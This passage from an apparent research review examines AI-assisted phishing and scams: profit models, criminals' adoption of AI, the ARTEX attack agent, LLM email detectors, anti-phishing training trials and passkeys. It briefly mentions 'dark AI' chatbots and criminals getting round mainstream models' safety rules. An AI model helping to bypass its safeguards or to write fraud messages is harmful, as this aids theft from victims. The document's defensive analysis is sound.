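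None of these group sizes is large for a criminal who can write to strangers anywhere. An attacker who buys or copies a finished tool would also avoid most of the $16,120. So the higher thresholds mainly weaken the argument that it is worth building a system to attack one medium-sized company or local community.

### What happens between the click and the money

The conversion rates are the weakest inputs. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to a gain, so they used rates from ordinary marketing, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. They accept that the rates for crime may differ. They could be higher, because people may type a password into a familiar-looking page more readily than they buy something from an advertisement, or lower, because a stolen password doesn't bring in money immediately,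 as a purchase does.

The model also leaves out the work that follows a click, and Heiding and colleagues say this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. At the university, where one recipient in ten clicks, a profit of 27 cents per message is $2.70 per click. That pays for less than five minutes of work on each person who clicks at the US wage, or 72 minutes at the global wage. The missing cost would be small if software could do most of this work too, but the model includes no estimate of that cost.

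Assuming a fixed payoff of $136 makes more sense for the mass theft of small sums than for business email compromise. The fraudsters at Appalachian State University obtained $1.9 million, enough to pay people to research the target for weeks. In an attack like that, automation saves some wages but doesn't change whether the attack is worth making.

The profit calculation doesn't apply to attackers who want information or disruption. Heiding and colleagues give the example of the 2016 spear phishing email to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They note that full automation isn't necessarily the best choice for a single message of that kind, because a little extra quality can be worth any amount of labour.

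### Limits that cheaper messages don't remove

Laundering may be the tightest limit. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need money mules to forward the money by an irreversible route. According to Herley, a mule is good for only one or two transfers before the bank starts cancelling them. He therefore thinks this business is limited by the supply of mules rather than the supply of stolen passwords. That would also explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. If AI doubled the number of stolen passwords but the number of mules stayed the same, most of the extra passwords would be worthless.

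Cryptocurrency loosens this limit because no bank can reverse a victim's payment. Thieves can also automate some of the laundering. Those who robbed Binance probably did, though exchanges and investigators still froze or intercepted a large part of that money.

Where banks are involved, their checks reduce the revenue from an attack however the deception worked. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may protect customers more than anything the customers do themselves. In the field calculation, AI spear phishing with free labour would stop being profitable if banks blocked about 85% of the thefts counted as successful in the model.

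Attackers also need a steady supply of domains and accounts to send from. Spam filters block domains that send too many suspicious emails, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that replacing them costs about one cent per message. Researchers once proposed charging a small fee to send email because such costs rise with every message. But the fee would have to be substantial to stop personal phishing. With free labour and the university's click rate, the attack would stay profitable until the cost of domains reached about 28 cents per message.

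Successful attacks also attract more criminals, who will use the same tools to target many of the same people and compete for the same money. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits in their model may not last, partly because people who see more phishing may learn to defend themselves better. However, if labour is free and the model's other assumptions hold, an AI-written personal message covers its cost at any click rate above 1.6%. The university's staff clicked at about six times that rate, even after a warning.

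## How far criminals have adopted AI

If AI spear phishing is as cheap and profitable as these estimates suggest, it should be widespread among criminals. Evidence about their use of AI comes mainly from criminal forums, people who have worked in scam compounds, and OpenAI, which can see what its customers type. Many fraudsters clearly use AI, but in most known cases it assists a person who still runs the fraud.

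### What forum members say about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, make the most thorough sceptical case. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from requests in plain language). They kept the 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

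Many of the threads have little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of these to be about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 new threads in a month. The program also missed many relevant threads. When the researchers checked it against six forum sections devoted to AI, it had assigned no topic to 44% of the threads.

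The conclusions therefore rest mainly on reading the discussions. Two researchers read 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. A language model had picked 2,603 of the threads because they seemed to be about vibe coding, and the other 600 came from random samples. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection alone would have been misleading, because the random threads contained other uses of AI that were far more common.

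Hughes and colleagues found that forum members were curious about AI but had changed little in practice. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots, supposedly built for crime, and members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used them to make anything that worked. The apparent developers of one such product, which soon left the market, wrote that it was only ChatGPT without restrictions. From late 2024, members also complained that ways around mainstream models' safety rules had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The researchers take this as good evidence that safeguards slow criminals down, even though a determined person can get past them.

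Forum members who could already program said that AI saved them time. Beginners still did better with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. Members almost never discussed using AI agents to run the administrative side of a criminal business.

AI had made more difference to schemes that earn tiny sums many times over. In search fraud, people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. They had begun generating the text with AI, partly because each page was earning less as Google's AI summaries and chatbots drew visitors away. Operators of social media bots used AI to make their accounts look less mechanical.

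Some romance scammers, and some people who sell sexual chat while posing as someone else, had also started using AI. Some used it to talk to more customers at once, and others to produce better pictures and voice messages for a few. One member described answering any message in a cloned voice and saving live deepfake video calls for the most doubtful customers. But members also complained that customers had grown wary of automated chat, and that some had left for AI companions. A few advised charging extra for a real person. If these complaints are accurate, automating conversation removes some of its value, because people trust conversation less once they know that software can produce it.

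### Why a criminal business might ignore a new tool

Hughes and colleagues explain the slow uptake by treating criminal groups as small technology firms. Such a firm adopts a tool only if someone can fit it to the firm's own work and it relieves whatever is holding the business back.

One account of how a criminal technique spreads has six stages. The right conditions have to exist, and someone has to get past the initial barriers, such as a lack of skill. The business then needs a way to grow, has to clear the bottlenecks that growth creates, and depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. Eventually so many people adopt the technique that they use up the available victims or money. Most experiments fail before they grow. Criminal firms find the process harder than lawful ones do because they have no outside investors, information spreads badly among them, rivals prey on them and the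 police arrest their staff.

Programming seldom limits these businesses. Since the 2000s criminals have been able to rent tools and services from specialists, so few need to write new software. The harder work is administration, handling customers and turning the proceeds into usable money, and a model that writes better code helps little with these tasks. Herley similarly argues that bank fraud is limited by a shortage of money mules, not of stolen passwords.

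The paper's title names two scenarios, one for the most that AI might change the criminal economy and one for the least. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (a name from a Japanese animated series), one person can buy a package of AI agents that does most of the work of a gang. In the second, "Vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and office work, and more beginners join in, but the business models stay the same. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even the second scenario may exaggerate what had happened by the end of 2025.

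This is persuasive for hacking, but much less so for social engineering. Conversation is the bottleneck in a romance-baiting compound. It occupied 87% of the staff in the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, so by the same theory adoption should be faster there. The forum evidence is also thinnest for social engineering. Threads about voice cloning and deepfakes in corporate fraud mostly discussed news reports, and Hughes and colleagues accept that their data offer little direct insight into such fraud. They studied forums that anyone can join, and excluded organised crime groups and states.

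They also draw conclusions from what forum members don't discuss. If AI worked well for some kind of crime, they would expect members to be selling tools and tutorials for it. That is reasonable, since members sell tutorials for almost everything, but a person with a profitable method has a good reason to keep it secret. Discussion of automated article writing fell steadily after an early peak, and the researchers suggest that this was because the method had become routine. This doesn't contradict their argument, because the other uses never had an early burst of people swapping tips. Still, if professional gangs had developed a working method in private, the forums would contain as little discussion of it as of a method that failed.

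### What workers in scam compounds say

Gressel and colleagues interviewed some of the people missing from the forums. They began asking about AI in late 2024, so only 34 of their 145 interviews with insiders cover it. All 34 said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Thirty described using a VPN, which hides a user's location, to access it. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

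In the routine uses, which at least three quarters of the 34 described, AI assisted workers. They had it polish rough drafts, translate messages, or write replies to the victim's side of the chat, which they pasted in, and then copied the result back into the conversation. They also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to reassure victims that the person in the photographs existed.

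Automation was less common. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described trials in which a model wrote many versions of the opening "wrong number" message, or in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. The second use is closest to the automated conversations in the researchers' 22-person experiment, but a worker was still in charge of every chat.

AI assistance can still change who gets attacked. The insiders mentioned victims who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that attackers might one day not need to speak a victim's language. This is now true in these compounds, where syndicates no longer need Spanish speakers to target Spanish-speaking victims, because workers can copy and paste translated messages.

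Insiders gave cost as the main reason for not going further, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its API, which lets software use the model directly. This is a little surprising, since CHATTERBOX, the system that posed as a victim, talked to hundreds of scammers for at most about $2 a day in model fees. The real obstacle may not be the price of the model. A compound would also have to build the system, supervise it and replace accounts when the provider banned them, and it already has a workforce that it barely pays. If police raids made that workforce harder to keep, AI could quickly become the cheaper option.

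The researchers found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample was not random, and some may have worked in the same places. Their agreement makes it very likely that ChatGPT was common in the compounds by 2025, but it doesn't show what share of compounds used it or whether those that did took more money as a result.

### What OpenAI sees its users doing

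OpenAI regularly publishes reports on criminal users it has banned. Three of them describe scam networks in some detail: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026).

| Operation | What staff did with the model's help | What ran without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams from Cambodia and Nigeria (October 2025) | Translated and wrote messages, filled websites and social media accounts | OpenAI describes nothing |
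| Dating scam aimed at Indonesian men (February 2026) | Wrote advertisements, translated messages, put emotional pressure on victims, kept accounts | The first chat with each target and part of the later chat |
| Fake law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims (February 2026) | Translated messages, imitated lawyers, forged membership cards | OpenAI describes nothing |
| Investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams from Cambodia (July 2026) | Translated messages, ran false personas, forged passports and legal notices | OpenAI describes nothing |

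One Cambodian group in the October publication invited people to WhatsApp groups about investing, where newcomers saw what looked like half a dozen independent members chatting about their trades and agreeing with each other. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and had the model translate it in a single block. Fraudsters could stage such a conversation before AI, but they needed someone who could write it in natural English.

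The dating scam is the clearest case of automation. Paid social media advertisements for a luxury dating service targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, he received both automated replies and messages from human staff using ChatGPT. Once he seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. The scammers then invented a final fee, collected as much as they could and blocked him.

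Software handled the stage at which most people drop out, and staff joined in as people came closer to paying. OpenAI calls the combination unusual. It also thinks that the targeted advertisements, which any business can buy, were a key reason people responded.

In 2026, the network in the July case was still advertising for human "chatters" to come to Poipet, a Cambodian border city, with flights, meals and visas included. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. A gang that had automated its conversations would have little reason to recruit and control workers this way.

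OpenAI has also caught users who appeared to work for states, a group that the forum study also excluded. The October publication describes Chinese-language accounts that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks, among others, which is consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence. The users had ChatGPT draft polite emails from supposed academics and conference organisers, and adjusted the tone and regional wording with some care, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also looked into having DeepSeek, a Chinese model, compile a list of targets from the web and write to each one, much like Czybik and colleagues' system. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

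All of these cases share that uncertainty because a company sees what people type into its own service and what its models reply, but usually can't see whether anyone sent the message, whether the recipient believed it or whether money changed hands. The dating scammers' messages implied that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. It began investigating the July network only after a tip from WhatsApp.

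OpenAI also cannot see what people do with other companies' models, or with open models on their own machines. Someone who wanted to automate a whole fraud would have good reason to choose an open model, because no provider can withdraw it. OpenAI's cases may therefore understate how much criminals automate, though they may also overstate it, because companies tend to write about their more interesting bans.

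OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. It doesn't explain how it made the estimate. The two uses are also hard to compare, because checking a suspicious text message protects one person, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The forum study ends in December 2025, and its authors allowed that a major innovation might break out in 2026. In hacking, one did.

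On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point, AI was finding large numbers of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to publicly available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

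Martin also quotes the agency as saying that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

Much of the official concern is about ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that tests an organisation's defences by attacking them. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces a November notice in which the FBI said that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation.

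The FBI followed this on 5 December with a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It concerns the same kind of AI agent. The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because of a presidential order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner adds that the FBI named no victims or culprits, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

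Very little of this concerns deceiving people. Faisal reports that the British incidents involved automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in services exposed to the internet. The FBI lists bursts of network traffic, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as signs of an attack. Its advice is mainly for organisations with exposed applications, customer portals and cloud systems. Some of the passwords may have come from phishing, but neither agency presents deception as the cause of the rise, so these warnings are not evidence of a wave of AI social engineering.

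ARTEX counts against part of the sceptical case. The FBI says that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once, which is close to the gang in a box that Hughes and colleagues thought remote. The NCSC is more restrained, saying that the weaknesses are old and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Both can be true, since an attack that was always possible becomes far more common when it is cheap and quick. The way ARTEX spread also fits the small-firm theory well, because criminals took a finished product from the security industry instead of inventing one. But the theory led Hughes and colleagues to expect slow change, and ARTEX spread in a few months.

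The same could happen with deception if someone releases an equally convenient tool for it. Automated intrusion also makes existing deceptions more valuable. If software can get from one stolen account to important systems in an afternoon, criminals can follow up passwords that were once not worth the effort.

### More crime, better crime or the same crime

Reported losses give little sign so far that AI has transformed business email compromise. According to the FBI, annual losses from this fraud more than doubled between 2018 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. In 2025, after three years when anyone could generate fluent emails for free, losses were $3 billion, only slightly higher than in 2023.

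These are only the losses that victims reported, and a flat total could hide substantial changes. Attackers may be deceiving more employees while banks stop more of the payments. Some may have moved to investment fraud, which costs victims more and is what romance-baiting leads to. Complaints are also a poor measure of AI's involvement, because victims can report a cloned voice or a chatbot only if they notice it, and they are unlikely to detect most of the assistance described in the compounds, such as translated messages or polished replies.

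AI could lead to more crime, make crime more effective, or only change the tools criminals use, and the evidence for each would look different. If AI mainly produces more crime, the number of victims should grow faster than the money lost, because it becomes worthwhile for fraudsters to pursue people with small savings. Victims should also appear in countries where the language used to be a barrier to fraudsters. The Indonesian dating scam, which had Chinese-speaking supervisors, fits this prediction, but a few such cases don't establish a trend.

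More effective scams would get a larger share of the people contacted to pay, or get more money from each person who pays. Complaint figures can't show whether this is happening because they leave out everyone who ignored the message. Email providers, phone companies and banks could come closer to measuring it by comparing the number of attempts they see with the number that end in a payment.

Most cases known so far are best described as criminals using AI to commit the same crimes with less work. If that is all that is happening, the number of victims and their losses should stay roughly the same. The criminals benefit by spending fewer hours on each victim or needing fewer staff with language skills, and outsiders would see this first in hiring. If a scam compound stopped recruiting people to message victims but kept up its income, that would be much stronger evidence of automation than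 widespread use of ChatGPT among its workers.

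## Detecting deceptive messages and training people to spot them

A deceptive message has to get past the organisation's filter and then convince its reader, whether a person or a model wrote it. Personal, fluent messages lack some of the evidence that filters rely on. Employers train staff to catch messages that filters miss, but in two large controlled studies, training barely changed how many people clicked.

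### What a filter can use

Email filters look at who sent a message, what it links to, whether other people have received something similar, and what it says.

| Evidence | How a filter uses it | What changes when each message is personal and fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's reputation | Checks whether the domain's owner authorised the message and whether the domain has sent spam before | Little, because the attacker still needs domains or accounts to send from |
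| Links and attachments | Compares them with known malicious sites and files, or opens them in a protected environment | Little, unless the message contains neither |
| Repetition | Looks for the same text, link or sender in many mailboxes | A lot for the text, less for links and senders that the attacker reuses |
| Text | Looks for wording typical of phishing, such as clumsy language and threats | A lot, because the message reads like ordinary mail |

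These checks can continue after delivery. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes mail gateways that rewrite links in order to inspect the destination when someone clicks. Security staff also update the organisation's blocklists with details from messages that employees report.

Language models most directly weaken the textual evidence that a message is deceptive. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites experiments by Afane and colleagues in which a model rephrased phishing emails. Gmail's spam filter, Apache SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint were all substantially worse at detecting the rephrased versions.

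The commercial filter at the university in Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 test messages. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the natural writing, which looked like legitimate mail whether a person or a model had produced it. But the links led to a harmless training page, so the filter probably had no malicious site to detect, though it might in a real attack. The researchers also note that their invented senders' names would have been a reliable signal, since they used the same few identities for many targets. An attacker can avoid this by changing names and domains more often, at some extra cost.

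AI can also examine the page behind a link. In tests described in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the Qwen model identified 65% of phishing websites, passed 5% as safe and rated the other 30% as uncertain. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of genuine sites, but rated many others as uncertain. An organisation would still have to decide whether to block the uncertain sites.

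None of this helps much against a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details, which may contain no link and may come from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox.

### A model that caught 97% of phishing

Heiding and colleagues got a much better result by asking language models how suspicious an email looked. They tested two models on 381 emails and counted an email as flagged if the model gave it a suspicion score of at least 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms.

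| Type of email | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI phishing aimed at real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI phishing aimed at invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

The overall detection rate depends on the mix of emails. AI had written 301 of the 363 phishing emails for the research, and Claude caught all 301. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. A company that mostly receives everyday phishing might therefore see a detection rate closer to 81%.

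GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing overall, so one model's success is weak evidence about AI detectors in general. Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of the phishing would probably have flagged a lot of legitimate mail too, because GPT-4o gave the AI phishing aimed at real people an average score of 32, compared with 22 for legitimate emails. Claude's averages were 83 and 15.

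In a smaller test of five models, detection improved when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious instead of what its purpose was. But one of the models, Mistral, then flagged many legitimate emails as well.

Claude may have caught the messages that the filter in Braunschweig missed, since it often based its suspicions on the sender's address and other details about the sender, but nobody gave the two systems the same emails. Both sets of messages also leave out a lot of real fraud. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a more recent comparison of AI detectors, reports the same weakness in its own test emails, which don't cover the full range of business mail or newer attacks such as QR-code phishing and fraudulent requests for bank transfers.

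### False alarms in a million messages

Only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 18. To rule out a false alarm rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm.

Because most mail is legitimate, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce many false alarms. Suppose an organisation receives a million messages, of which one in a thousand is deceptive. A detector that catches 97% of the deceptive messages will flag 970 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 legitimate messages, it will produce 999 false alarms. It classifies nearly 99.9% of all messages correctly, but slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong.

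| False alarm rate | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 15% | 149,850 | 0.6% |

The last row shows a rate that can't be confidently ruled out with only 18 emails, not an estimate of Claude's performance. Other evidence suggests false alarms are a real problem. Litvak's email agents often blocked legitimate mail, though their task was different and many of the models were weaker.

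The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system handles the flagged message. A warning above a genuine invoice wastes a few seconds, but blocking the invoice may delay a payment until someone finds it. An organisation can reserve blocking for the highest scores, provided the scores reflect how likely a message is to be deceptive. *JEV vs. LLMs* therefore recommends that researchers report how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, along with its mistakes, speed and cost.

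Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails and that most models would already save more than they cost. In the example above, the organisation spends $3 to $9 for each deceptive message, because it also pays to screen the 999 legitimate ones, while an attacker can write a personalised message for a few cents.

Whether screening is worth the money depends on how much the organisation could lose. In Heiding's profit model, an AI phishing message brings the attacker $1.72 on average, even at the high click rate among the study's volunteers. Losses of that size wouldn't justify screening every email at these prices. But preventing one theft as large as Appalachian State's $1.9 million would pay for screening more than 200 million emails. Organisations can also save money by running cheaper checks first and sending only the doubtful messages to a model.

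### Scams in which each message looks harmless

Checking messages one at a time works particularly badly against romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools that developers use to screen text for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day conversations, with 30 to 50 turns a day, covering the first two stages of the fraud. Three specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism.

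The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the others 2% or less, but none of the tools detected the fraud, and every flag was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool classified a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

Llama Guard did much better on other scams. It flagged 97.6% of conversations about fake tax debts, which contained threats and urgent demands, and 75.6% of those in which a fraudster pretended to have overpaid for goods. The other two tools missed all of these as well because their developers built them mainly to find abusive language, so their failure on romance-baiting is unsurprising. Llama Guard's failure is more informative, because it could recognise fraud when the messages themselves looked suspicious. Romance-baiting messages are mostly compliments,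 questions about someone's day and stories about work.

Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing whole conversations for patterns such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. This should work better, but the pattern may become clear only after the victim has come to trust the scammer. Scammers also often ask to move to another app, and if the victim agrees, neither app's operator sees the whole conversation. False alarms would be a problem here too, since plenty of real friends become close quickly and talk about investments.

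### Detection during a live call

Some companies are now trying to detect deception during live conversations. Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, attributes the growing use of real-time AI tools against deepfakes to the shortcomings of training. This growth is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the tools are accurate, and vendors have an interest in presenting their products well. The most useful test would be an independent trial on ordinary phone calls, with missed fakes and false alarms reported separately.

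Calls have the same base-rate problem as email, but staff have less time to check each warning. In a hypothetical example, a company takes 10,000 calls a day, and one of them uses a cloned voice. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Staff who must question 100 real customers to find one impostor may soon ignore the warnings.

A tool that detects synthetic voices would also miss a human impostor speaking in their own voice. A tool that analysed the caller's request, such as a password reset or an urgent payment, could in principle catch both human and AI fraudsters, but real employees make those requests too.

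### Two controlled studies of training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. For eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The organisation had randomly divided the staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

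About 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, averaged across the ten emails. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

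Ho and colleagues also looked at the security course every employee had to take once a year. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

One reason for the small effect is that the monthly exercises trained only people who clicked, and most of them paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running such a programme, but careful study of the material might have a larger effect.

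People who completed an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received the same kind of training but didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page showed no similar advantage. But finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, so the people who did may have been more conscientious than those who finished a page with a button at the bottom.

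Rozema and Davis avoided this problem by training people before testing them. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to three groups. One watched videos and took a quiz, another did the same and then practised on sample emails, and the third had no training until after the study. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

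| Group | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The untrained group was small because, for regulatory reasons, the company needed most staff to complete their training. With only about 45 clicks in that group, training could still have reduced the click rate by around two percentage points, roughly the benefit at UC San Diego Health, but a large benefit is unlikely.

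Training may have worked better against the most convincing emails. Rozema and Davis graded each email's difficulty with the NIST Phish Scale, which is based on the number of visible warning signs and how well the email fits the recipient's work. The click rate rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. Training's effect on clicks was more than nine percentage points better for hard emails than for easy ones. This would be encouraging, since good spear phishing belongs in the hard category. However, probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, and training seemed to increase clicks on easy ones, so the pattern needs confirming.

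### The evidence in favour of training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable workplace results. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. Within six months, the success rate of the simulated attacks had halved.

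Compulsory training deals with people closing the page, but this study can't show how much of the improvement the training caused. Every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails' success rates also ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in which emails staff received could have produced much of the drop.

People can learn to recognise phishing when they engage with the training material. Schöni, Roch and colleagues found that participants detected phishing emails better after training, especially when it was personalised. Ho and colleagues note that volunteers in earlier laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, unlike most of the hospital's staff. They also cite research that found the benefits faded within months, and an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than emails warning of the consequences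 of failing another test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

Training might also be more effective if employers chose better content. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Someone who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

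Training pages that urged people to report suspicious messages, or explained how a message played on their emotions, largely removed this increase. Pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email made it slightly worse. But the university did not assign the pages at random, and each campaign had its own email and its own page, so it is hard to be sure that the pages caused these differences.

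Nearly all of this research concerns email. Help Net Security quotes Verizon saying it "struggled to find companies" that run simulated voice attacks. The best sign that preparation helps against phone attacks is still the ViKing experiment, in which warnings given just before the calls reduced disclosures.

### Staff as an early warning system

An employee who reports a suspicious message can protect colleagues who would have believed it. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested this with 14,000 participants at a company over 15 months. It found that employees' reports detected phishing campaigns quickly, and that enough people kept reporting throughout the study to keep the method useful.

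Rozema and Davis measured the speed of reporting more closely. Half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For nine of the 17 simulated emails that people both clicked and reported, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. That is enough time to remove the message from other mailboxes if the response is automatic, but perhaps not if an analyst has to read the report first. Training did not clearly make reports arrive sooner. However, according to the internet security company DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 breach report suggested that training people to report phishing was having an effect.

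Reporting works best when many people receive the same message. In Rozema and Davis's study, 9.6% of employees reported the email they received. If each recipient independently has that chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is nearly 100% for a message sent to 100 people, about 64% for one sent to ten, and 9.6% for one sent to a single person.

AI spear phishing falls between these cases, because one campaign can reach thousands of people without sending the same text twice. A report from one recipient helps the others only if the security team can link the messages through a shared feature, such as a domain or a sender's name. People may also report personalized messages less often, as the survey by Francia and colleagues suggested.

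## Verifying who is asking and whether the request is real

Filters and staff will both miss some deceptive messages, so organisations also need checks that work even when a message is completely convincing. These checks have to rely on something the attacker can't imitate. A familiar voice is no longer enough, because listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. A face on a video call isn't enough either, and a language model can copy a colleague's writing style from a hijacked mailbox. Private-sounding facts also prove little, because a program can research a stranger for a few cents.

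Most checks that still work depend on something the two sides arranged before the attacker made contact, such as a cryptographic key or a phone number in a signed contract. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its July 2025 identity guidelines, prohibits login systems from recognising people by voice.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key, that can replace a password. The user's phone, computer or security key (a small USB device) holds the private key, and the website gets only the public one. The private key can produce a signature for a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but can't produce one. ImperialViolet (2024), an online book about the technology, explains the design in detail. In outline, a login has five steps:

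1. The website sends the user's browser a challenge, which is a long random number that it makes up for this login.
2. The browser adds the address of the site that the user is actually visiting and passes both to the device.
3. The device looks for a key that it created for that address. If it finds one, it asks the user for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address together, and the browser sends back the signature.
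5. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

Suppose a user of example.com follows a link to a fake site at exampl3.com. The fake site can fetch a real challenge from example.com and pass it on. The browser reports the address as exampl3.com, and the device has no key for that address, so it doesn't sign. Even if it did, the signature would cover the wrong address and the genuine site would reject it. Correcting the address would invalidate the signature, and the attacker would need the private key to make a new one. An old signature wouldn't work either, because each login has a different challenge.

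A one-time code isn't tied to a website's address, so a fake page can relay it to the genuine site. For this reason, NIST doesn't count any typed code as phishing-resistant. Its definition requires a phishing-resistant login to protect the secret "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". That requirement is sensible, since training did little to improve vigilance in the controlled studies.

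### What happened at Google and Cloudflare

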